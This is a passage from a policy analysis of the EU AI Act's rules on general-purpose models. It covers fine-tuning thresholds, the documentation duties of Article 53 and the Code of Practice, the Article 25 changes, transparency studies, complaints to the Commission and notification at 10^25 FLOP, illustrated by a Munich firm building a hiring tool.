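The one-third rule relies on compute, which can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another of the studies for the Joint Research Centre, points out that some methods of further training use far less compute than others. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Two companies could therefore change a model's behaviour to a similar extent with very different amounts of compute.

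It also matters whether a change adds or removes knowledge or skills, because removing them from a model is much easier than adding them. The researchers also distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A short round of training might teach a model to answer dangerous questions that it used to refuse, which would increase the risk without changing its abilities. No compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses would reliably catch this kind of training.

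Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the two models instead. One method adds up the differences between their four ability scores from the test of generality. If a modification raised a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and lowered its comprehension score by 0.3, the distance between the two versions would be 0.8. Regulators would treat the modified version as a new model if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

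Another method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. A similarity of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models would.

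The two methods can give different results. A modified model may get different questions wrong while keeping the same overall abilities, or it may answer every easy question as before but solve many more hard ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities, because the Act is concerned with models that do many things. That is reasonable for the lower tier. For the upper tier, however, a narrow change such as new expertise in biological weapons can matter most, and the average score on a broad test could easily hide it. Comparing answers to questions from the dangerous field would be more likely to reveal it.

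Neither method comes with a threshold, and both require far more work than adding up chip-hours. The researchers therefore suggest testing when compute is a good enough substitute for them. Regulators would apply a common fine-tuning method, such as LoRA, to several models in varying amounts and measure how much each model's abilities change. They would set a threshold for that fine-tuning method only if compute, or another easily measured quantity, predicted the change. The study contains no such experiments, so it gives no reason to prefer a threshold of a third to, say, a tenth.

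For a firm like the one in Munich, the present rule is still a reasonable compromise. Repeating a large set of tests after every round of fine-tuning would be expensive, and the rules for high-risk systems will eventually require the firm to check the finished hiring tool anyway. The case for testing behaviour is much stronger when someone modifies a model with systemic risk and releases the result, since the original provider's safety assessment may no longer hold. The European Commission's legal standard, a significant change in "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", allows for such testing. The Commission is less flexible in its published answers to common questions, where it tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that made a dangerous change with less compute could cite that statement in its defence.

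## What must a model's maker tell the companies that build on it?

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model provider to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system. A company only has to intend to integrate the model, so the Munich firm can ask for the documentation while it is still comparing suppliers.

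### The duty, its minimum and its limit

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this documentation must give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, so a model provider that supplies every item but leaves its customers with a false picture of the model has not met the duty.

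The European Commission's *Recital 101* page explains this rule slightly more broadly. It mentions obligations "under this or other regulations", whereas the article covers only those under the AI Act. The Munich firm must also comply with data protection and equal-treatment law, but it would have a weaker claim to information it needed only for those purposes. The difference is probably small in practice, because the same facts about bias tend to matter under all these laws.

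The duty is also "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It makes more sense to read this as letting a provider limit the detail it gives on an item in Annex XII than as letting it skip the item, because a minimum list would be of little use if each provider could decide alone what to omit. A provider could still argue that it may leave out an item if disclosing it would reveal a secret, since the reservation comes before both the aims and the minimum list.

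### What Annex XII contains

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the items but doesn't explain their purpose, so the right-hand column below gives the most likely use for each.

| Item in Annex XII | What a downstream provider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Check whether the maker had anything like the planned product in mind |
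| Acceptable use policies | Find out whether the maker forbids the planned use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Tell versions apart, and choose between an API and a copy to run itself |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Connect the model to a database of job applications, for example |
| Versions of relevant software | Avoid incompatible tools |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Estimate speed, running costs and hardware needs |
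| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Work out whether a scanned CV or a forty-page application will fit |
| Licence | Check whether it may modify the model or sell products based on it |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | Build the product |
| Type, origin and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation | Judge what the model is likely to know and what biases it may have |

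Most of these items help an engineer connect the model to a product. Only the item on data helps much in judging how well or how fairly the model will rank applicants, and it is indirect evidence. The annex doesn't mention test results or known weaknesses. Any duty to supply those would have to come from the general aim of giving companies a good understanding of the model.

The Commission could add evaluation results to the minimum without a new law, because Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments".

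### What authorities can see and downstream providers cannot

Article 53(1)(a) requires a second, fuller set of documents, which the provider gives to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. These documents must cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results. Annex XI, which lists the minimum content, repeats most of Annex XII and adds the main design choices, the amount and characteristics of the data, methods for detecting bias, training compute and energy consumption.

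The division is clearest in the *Model Documentation Form*, a template in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The form combines both annexes and marks who should get each entry. Outside experts led the drafting, and Rishi Bommasani, first author of the Stanford report on foundation models, co-chaired the working group. The table lists some of the entries.

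| Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad categories of data sources, and how the provider cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
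| Main steps of training and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject areas, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

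Downstream providers get less detail about the number of parameters than Annex XII appears to require. The annex lists the number itself, but the form gives them only a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. A model at the top of that range has three times as many parameters as one at the bottom and can be much more expensive to run. The reservation for trade secrets could justify giving a range when a developer keeps the number secret, but the form uses ranges for every developer.

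Downstream providers don't get the figure for training compute either. A firm that trains the model further needs it to apply the Commission's one-third test. The firm can ask for the figure, and has a good argument that it can't know its own obligations without it.

There are sound reasons to give customers less information than authorities get. A customer may also be a competitor, or may supply one, and a competitor could benefit from a detailed account of how the model was trained. Authorities have no products to sell, and the Act binds them to confidentiality. This argument is strong for training methods and compute, but much weaker for the languages in the data or the measures against bias. A rival would gain little from a general description of either, while a downstream provider could gain a lot.

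The form has no entry for evaluation results or known limitations, even in the parts meant for authorities. A provider could complete every field without reporting a single test, although Article 53(1)(a) requires its technical documentation to include evaluation results. (For models with systemic risk, the Code covers evaluation in its chapter on safety and security.) The closest the form comes to a warning is the entry on the types of AI system the model suits, where the provider may instead list the types it does not suit.

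The entries are also short. The form recommends a length for each of the seven free-text answers that go to downstream providers, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 300 on the types of system it suits, for a total of about 1,100 words.

### Requests, deadlines and updates under the Code

A model provider that signs the Code commits to having all the information listed in the form ready when it places the model on the market, though it may use another format. It should give downstream providers the part meant for them without waiting for a request. It must also publish contact details, normally on its website, so that downstream providers and the AI Office can ask for documentation.

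A downstream provider may also ask for information beyond the form. The signatory must supply it if the downstream provider needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product and to comply with the Act. The law firm Freshfields takes this to mean that the downstream provider must explain why it needs the information. The Code doesn't expressly require an explanation, but a request without one is easier to refuse. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, "save for exceptional circumstances".

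The 14-day limit applies only to this additional information. The Code sets no deadline for the standard documentation, and the AI Office sets a deadline in each of its requests. The reservation for trade secrets also appears in the Code's sentence on additional information but not in the one on standard documentation. A signatory would therefore find it hard to cite secrecy as a reason for withholding an entry that the form marks for downstream providers.

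The Code's system of requests is practical because no model provider can predict what matters to a thousand different products, and a document that tried to cover them all would be unreadable. But customers can ask only about problems they suspect. If the AI company knows that its model reads Polish CVs badly and the Munich firm has never considered the question, the 14-day limit doesn't help. Article 53 places the duty to inform on the provider, and relying on customers to ask the right questions only partly fulfils it.

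Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release new versions of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after placing the model on the market, and protect the records from unintended alteration. The Code doesn't require them to warn customers before changing a model. The firm in Munich uses the model through an API, so the AI company could switch it to a new version, and the firm might notice only when its rankings changed.

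The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider that hasn't signed must still provide the same documentation under Article 53, but it hasn't promised to answer within 14 days. It must also use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

### Free and open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

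The Commission interprets these conditions strictly in its guidelines. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. The provider can't charge for the model or offer it only on its own website alongside paid advertising. It may sell technical support, as long as customers can use the model without buying it.

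The exemption assumes that a model is already transparent if anyone can download and examine it, which is only partly true. A firm can test a downloaded model as much as it likes, with no risk that the developer will change it, but it can't learn from the weights what data the developer used or which faults the developer already knows about. The guidelines partly address this by requiring the published information on usage to cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations. An open-source developer must therefore describe its model's limitations to qualify for the exemption, while a company selling access through an API can complete the Code's form without mentioning any.

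Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because the weights reveal little about either.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Publishing such a model's weights lets independent researchers study it, but it also lets anyone remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Authorities therefore have more reason to want the documentation. A developer that can pay for 10^25 FLOP of training also has a weak claim to the usual reason for exempting open-source developers, which is that paperwork would overwhelm small teams and volunteers.

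### What Article 25 adds for high-risk products

Article 53 applies whatever the downstream product is for. If the product is a high-risk AI system, Article 25 adds duties between the system's provider and its suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote two paragraphs of Article 25 in July 2026. According to a law firm's note, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), none of the institutions' positions before the final negotiations included these changes.

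Paragraph 2 concerns companies that take over responsibility for somebody else's AI system. Suppose an AI company sells an office assistant that drafts letters and summarises documents, and a recruitment agency turns it into a tool for ranking applicants. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI company has to cooperate with it. The amended paragraph sets out what this includes, where relevant:

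- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems
- information about "known limitations and failure modes"
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is the explicit duty to disclose weaknesses that Annex XII lacks, but it binds only the company that first placed the AI *system* on the market. The firm in Munich built its own system on a model, so it has no claim under this paragraph against a company that supplied only the model. Some suppliers are harder to classify because they provide more than a model. A customer could argue, for example, that an API with web search, content filters and stored instructions is a system.

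Even the provider of a system can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. As in the Council's 2022 proposal, a single sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The exception is fairer here, however, because the recruitment agency would be ignoring an express instruction and could reasonably be expected to choose another product.

Paragraph 4 does apply to the AI company in the hiring example. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Parliament and the Council added "AI model" to the list of supplies. The list had previously named AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but the paragraph already implied that it covered general-purpose models, because its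 exception for open-source suppliers did not extend to them.

That exception has the odd result that a developer that publishes a general-purpose model free of charge owes downstream providers no documentation under Article 53, but paragraph 4 requires it to have a written agreement with any of them that builds a high-risk system on the model. The developer may not know who has downloaded the model, and legislators don't explain how the two would reach an agreement. A published licence with detailed technical information may be the most that a downstream provider can expect.

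Paragraph 4 also sets no minimum content for the agreement. The Munich firm may want a list of known failures and advance notice of changes, but a small customer usually has to accept a large supplier's standard terms. The AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for such contracts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the article's protection for trade secrets covers paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4. This may be a drafting error, since paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. If courts applied the wording literally, a supplier could not rely on Article 25 to keep secrets out of the agreement, but other laws on trade secrets would still apply.

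Legislators postponed Article 25 along with other rules for high-risk systems, so it will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, Article 53 is the Munich firm's main legal basis under the Act for requesting information.

### The hiring tool, from the model to the applicant

As the provider of a high-risk system, the Munich firm will need the technical documentation specified in Annex IV. The following table compares the main items with what the firm would receive from an AI company that has signed the Code, completed the form and volunteered nothing else.

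| What the Munich firm must document | What it receives without asking | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside models or tools it used, and how | Model name and version, release dates, instructions for integration | Little |
| The system's general logic, main design choices and what it optimises for | A brief description of the model's architecture | What the AI company trained the model to optimise for, and why |
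| Computing resources used to develop, train and test the system | Nothing | The model's training compute |
| Training data, where relevant: origin, scope, characteristics, selection and cleaning | Broad categories of sources, cleaning methods | Languages, regions and subject areas, and how the AI company selected the data |
| Tests of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination | Nothing | Results of the AI company's own tests |
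| Capabilities and limitations, including accuracy for particular groups of people | Intended uses and suitable kinds of product | Known weaknesses |
| Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | Updated documentation | Warning before the model changes |

Some of these gaps may not matter legally. Annex IV applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and it isn't clear how much a firm must document about a model it bought from someone else. It would be unreasonable to penalise the firm for omitting a training compute figure that its supplier was entitled to keep from it. The gaps on testing and limitations are more serious. The firm must state how accurate its tool is for the people it will rank, but the standard documentation contains almost nothing to base this on.

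To find out, the firm can ask the AI company which languages it tested the model in, how the model performed in Polish, and whether anyone checked how it treats gaps in employment. These questions concern the model's limitations and the firm's duties, so a signatory to the Code should answer within 14 days. But neither Article 53 nor the Code expressly requires the AI company to run a new test if it has no results to share.

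The firm can also run its own tests on the tool. It could submit the same CV in German and in Polish, or with and without a two-year gap for childcare, and compare the rankings. These tests are better evidence about the finished product than anything the AI company could provide, though information about the training data would show the firm what to test first.

Testing for ethnic or health-related bias may require sensitive personal data, which EU law normally restricts. Article 4a, which Parliament and the Council added in July 2026, lets the firm use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, if other data would not be enough and the firm applies strict safeguards. The firm can rely on this now, while it prepares for the high-risk rules. A small or medium-sized firm may also use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce, for its technical documentation.

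The firm can go on selling the tool without meeting the high-risk rules if it puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards. But switching to a new language model might well count as a significant change, and few companies are likely to keep the same model for years.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the supermarket must follow the Munich firm's instructions for use, monitor how the tool works and assign competent staff to oversee it. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. The supermarket depends on the firm's instructions to learn the tool's limits, and these will omit any weakness that the AI company didn't disclose and the firm didn't find. The applicant learns that software helped to rank her, but Article 53 gives her no right to see any of the model's documentation.

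A national authority investigating the tool has better access to information about the model than the firm that made the tool. It can ask the AI Office to obtain the parts of the model's documentation that are strictly necessary for its investigation, including details of the languages in the training data and the measures against bias. The authority must keep what it learns confidential, so it could find the likely cause of a fault in the tool and be unable to share the details with the firm that has to correct it.

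## Do downstream companies get the information they need?

Before the Munich firm chooses a model, it can read the AI company's advertising, try the model on a few dozen CVs and ask questions. The AI company knows far more because it chose the training data, tested the model before release and hears complaints from other customers. Compulsory disclosure should narrow this gap, but a law is necessary only if the AI company would otherwise withhold the information.

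### Would the market supply the information anyway?

Economists have long argued that such an information gap can drive good products out of a market. If buyers can't tell good models from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so a developer that spends heavily on finding and correcting faults can't recover the cost. Eventually it cuts back on that work or stops selling, average quality falls, and buyers will pay even less. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after American slang for a bad used car.

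Another classic argument, summarised in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), is that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily. If buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller will reveal its quality. The second best will follow so that buyers don't mistake it for a worse one, and so on until only the worst seller stays silent.

In practice, sellers tend to publish favourable information and withhold the rest. Erlei and colleagues point to nutrition labels, which makers of healthier food often adopted voluntarily while others did not. Compulsory labels showed buyers the unfavourable information too, and demand shifted. AI models fit the theory's conditions poorly, because quality is hard to verify and depends on the task. If a developer publishes no results for Polish CVs, a buyer can't tell whether it never tested its model on them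 or tested it and got bad results.

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment with 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a loan application, a picture of skin or a hotel review that might be fake. They could decide themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

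When six of the ten systems were bad, a system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, less than the 55% the researchers expected of people working alone. A system with a high score would be right 65% of the time. Participants who saw the scores chose much better systems, and this benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit was smaller when nine of the ten were bad. Another group of 30 participants had enough information to identify the one good system among nine bad ones every time, but they used that system for only about 58% of decisions.

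The participants were individuals, not companies, and the scores came from the researchers rather than from sellers with a reason to hide information. The results support requiring sellers to disclose a few reliable facts more than they support requiring long documents.

A buyer could instead insist that its contract require the AI company to provide the information. A large buyer might succeed, but the Munich firm will probably have to accept the standard terms. Even two companies with equal bargaining power have little reason to bargain on behalf of the applicant, who has no say in the contract but suffers if the tool ranks her wrongly.

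The legal argument for disclosure starts with who can prevent that harm. The AI Act will make the Munich firm responsible for its hiring tool, but some of the tool's faults may come from a model that only the AI company can fully inspect. Holding the firm responsible makes sense only if it can get the information it needs to find those faults.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied almost exactly this case. The team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, drew up a checklist for a hiring tool that uses another company's model without further training. It includes whether the tool's provider has analysed the risks of relying on a model that it can't fully examine and that someone else can update. The researchers conclude that the provider's ability to comply depends on information that the Act only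 partly guarantees. They analysed the law and a simplified example, not what a real supplier handed over. Still, if a large bank expects gaps, a small firm is unlikely to close them by negotiating.

The Act may require more of model providers than its lists include. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. They depend on the system's provider for information, and that provider depends on the model's provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that model providers may have to assess their models for some kinds of unfairness and share the results. That would help the Munich firm a great deal, but the wording of Article 53 supports a duty to pass on existing information more clearly than a duty to produce it.

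### What developers disclose in public

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Each company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

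Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then contest the results. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the Index, also helped write the Code of Practice.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, followed by two start-ups that sell mainly to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

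The average had been 37 in 2023, for ten companies, and 58 in 2024, for fourteen. The researchers then kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the fall since 2024 doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. The seven that wrote one in 2025 averaged 54 points and the other six 25, so the score partly reflects how much effort a company put in.

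The averages for individual topics are more useful to a company choosing a model.

| Topic | Average share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages, subject areas, outside access | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Which products and customers use it | 29% |
| Risks, and tests for them | 32% |
| Basic facts such as size and architecture | 38% |
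| Capabilities, and tests of them | 40% |
| Release, including versions and change logs | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards and guidance for companies that build on the model | 75% |

Developers are fairly open about what customers may do with a model and how to protect a product built on it, but they reveal much less about what went into the model. No more than two of the 13 developers published the mix of languages in their training data, which would help customers judge how well a model handles Polish, for example. Twelve published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

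The Index also gives some support to those who trust the market. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and the developers of many of the most capable models scored well below the other three. A firm that needs one of those models can't simply switch to IBM's to get more information.

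A model's maker also needs information from downstream companies. Suppose several hiring tools built on one model mark down applicants with gaps in employment. If the maker hears about the problem, it is well placed to notice the pattern and warn other companies that use the model. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. IBM and Writer said they lacked this information because the companies running their models didn't share it.

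The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later review by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, covered 13 organisations and more than 150 documents. It found more public information than before on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still no way to tell how often harms and serious incidents occur.

All of this concerns public disclosure, but Article 53 lets a model provider inform its customers privately, so a company with a low score could still send the Munich firm excellent documentation. Wan and colleagues scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the Act's duties applied. Signatories of the Code averaged 11.2 points more than the others, but the researchers doubt that the Code had yet influenced the scores. The Index therefore can't show whether the private documentation that signatories now owe their customers is any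 good, and neither can the other studies of published documents below.

### What developers ask for, and what model cards contain

When software developers build on someone else's model, many of their problems are practical. For *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 8,373 problem reports from 31 open-source projects and found 840 about using ready-made models. They sorted the difficulties into seven groups, including performance, hardware limits, software compatibility and documentation. Reports about models took significantly longer to resolve than other reports. The projects came from a dataset collected in July 2023 and used downloadable models, so the findings may not hold for a firm that uses a recent model through an API.

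Developers who write instructions for a language model into their software are closer to the Munich firm's situation. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 of them in 2024. The researchers asked them to change their instructions and used the questions that arose to compile an initial list of 41 things the developers needed to know. The group was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the study can show the variety of such needs, but not how common each one is among European companies.

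Annex XII covers some of the practical questions, with items such as software versions, input formats and integration instructions. Questions about fairness and reliability are harder, and model cards often cover them poorly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% bias, often superficially, and about 60% named uses the model was unsuitable for.

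Mamirov and colleagues also used language models to find and rate the public documentation of 50 models. They rated xAI's documentation about 80% complete, although xAI tied for last place in the Index. The two studies assessed different models, and Mamirov and colleagues gave nearly half of the marks for information on safety and serious risks, while the Index also covers topics such as training costs and business customers. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on the questions asked, so a single score is a poor guide for a buyer with a particular product in mind.

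Other reviews found similar gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, such as those for fairness and privacy. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), developers' reporting on bias has declined, while academics and non-profits test for it more thoroughly. Interviews for that study suggest that reporting falls short because developers often give low priority to disclosing what only they know, such as the origin of their data, unless disclosure helps sell the product or a law requires it.

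### Secrets, costs and unreadable documents

Developers' most common objection to disclosure is that it would give away trade secrets. *Model Maps* (2026), which proposes a way to document which models and datasets went into a new model, predicts that they will raise this objection about their training data. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on the resources used to build its model, including the cost, so a company can reveal a great deal and stay in business. But IBM estimated that cost at only $10 million, and a developer that has spent a hundred times as much on a leading model has more to lose from disclosure.

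The objection is weakest for the information that the Munich firm needs most. A competitor could use the fact that a model reads Polish badly to win customers, but not to copy the model. Similarly, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for disclosure to make AI fairer but does not call for details of training data or fine-tuning, partly because developers often treat these details as secret and partly because nobody yet knows how to draw useful conclusions from them.

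According to the same paper, broad disclosure duties could burden small companies and strengthen large ones. But two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, have disclosed more than Google, and sharing the results of tests a developer has already run costs little. Requiring every developer to test its model for every possible use would cost far more, which is a good reason to leave tests of the finished product to the company that builds it.

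A third worry is that developers will comply by producing documents that nobody can use. *Model Maps* gives the example of the Californian law AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data (data generated by software) but not exactly where it came from. Such a vague requirement lets developers comply while disclosing little. Inconsistent headings also make it slow to compare suppliers. Mamirov and colleagues found information on how to use a model under 97 different headings, and they recommend a common core of 20 to 30 fields that software can read. The Code's form moves in that direction but has no entry for known weaknesses.

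### Test results that don't carry over, and models that change

The Munich firm may learn little about its own product even from an honestly reported test result, because a model can do well on general reading tests and still misjudge a nurse's CV. The firm also needs to know how the tester ran the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 202 of them omitted how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers, how long the answers could be, or both. On one mathematics test, MATH-500, the published scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Outsiders had produced 87% of all the results, so OpenAI could not fix the gaps in reporting just by improving its own documentation.

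This is a good reason not to rely on the maker's tests, but a poor reason to keep them private. If the maker discloses that its model is less accurate in Polish than in German, the firm knows what to test first. The result is useful only if it comes with the settings and a description of the test, so that the firm can repeat the test with its own instructions and real applications.

Any result can also become outdated when the model changes. All 13 companies in the Index published a change log, a list of updates to the model. But six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not explain how they number versions and retire old ones, so customers may find it hard to confirm they are using the right version. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that only a few system cards, which describe a whole AI system rather than just the model, record failures and corrections over time. Mamirov and colleagues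 also observed that major updates rarely lead to matching changes in the documentation.

These studies looked at documents and did not measure how often developers change a model without telling customers. A change log lists only what the developer chooses to record, and an adjustment that seems trivial to the developer could reorder a list of applicants. The firm can protect itself by regularly re-ranking a fixed set of test CVs. A contract that lets it stay on one version for several months would help more, because it could then test the new version before switching.

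Few suppliers will offer such terms to a small customer unprompted. Voluntary template terms from the AI Office might help, but Punzi and colleagues noted in November 2026 that the office had not yet published any. They mention existing templates, such as the clauses for public bodies buying AI. A firm could adapt these, though its supplier would still have to agree.

### Complaining to the Commission

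Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain if a model provider doesn't supply the required information. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give a point of contact at the model provider, describe the facts, cite the provisions concerned and explain how the provider broke them.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has been online since 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the duties. The Munich firm would fill in and sign a form in any official EU language, explain why it counts as a downstream provider, attach any evidence it has and email everything to the AI Office. The channel covers all the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55, so the firm could also complain about a missing summary of training content.

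The right to complain seems narrower than the right to information. Article 53 also covers companies that only intend to build on a model, but the right to complain belongs to downstream providers, which the Act defines as those whose AI systems integrate a model. A firm that is still comparing suppliers may therefore be unable to complain, although that is when good documentation would help it most. A complaint about an older model would also be premature if its provider still has until August 2027 to comply.

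The firm can't complain anonymously. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. The Commission also keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing the case. A small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier whose model its whole product depends on. A separate Commission tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from eligible individuals with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer.

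It may also be hard to prove that documentation is inadequate, since the firm can't see what the provider left out. A complete lack of documentation is easier to prove. The European Commission considers that model providers must supply the documentation proactively, whether or not they signed the Code, unless their model falls under the open-source exemption. A firm that has received nothing from a non-exempt provider can report that. For anything beyond the standard documentation, the firm should first send a written request that explains why it needs the information. If a signatory of the Code refuses or lets the 14 days pass, the firm has dated evidence to attach to its report.

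The Commission says it will examine what it receives, but its page gives no deadline for a decision and no assurance that the complainant will get the missing information. A firm that needs to know within weeks how its tool handles Polish CVs will still have to test the model itself or find another supplier.

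## What happens when a model passes the 10^25 threshold?

Suppose the AI company that supplies the Munich firm plans a new language model and expects to train it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model can enter the AI Act's upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It can also enter if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The planned model would use three times the threshold, so it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

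### Notifying the Commission, often before training starts

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. Developers reserve chips well before a large training run, so they know roughly how much computation it will take. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

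The table gives a timeline for the company's model, using invented dates. In this example, the company has signed the Code of Practice and trains on 20,000 H100 chips at half their maximum speed.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company settles its training plan | The two weeks for notification begin |
| 15 March | The company notifies the Commission | This is the last possible day |
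| 5 April | Training starts | Risk assessment and protection of the weights, in proportion to the risk |
| 12 April | The company approves its safety and security framework | The Code allows four weeks from notification |
| 17 April | The model passes 10^25 FLOP | The upper tier's duties apply in full |
| 10 May | The training run ends | Testing and risk assessment continue |
| 1 September | The company releases the model | A full risk assessment must be complete, and a report on it must reach the AI Office |
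| 1 March 2028 | The model is still one of the company's most capable | An updated report is due if the model's abilities or behaviour have changed |

The notification must give the model's estimated training compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at the estimate. Early notice gives the AI Office months to ask questions before any customer can use the model, but nobody can test it then because it doesn't exist yet.

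A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep track of its compute, even after release, and notify the Commission if its own further training takes the total past the threshold.

### Arguing that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier

Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider may contest in its notification by arguing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and expects test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its architecture, its data and the tools it will use.

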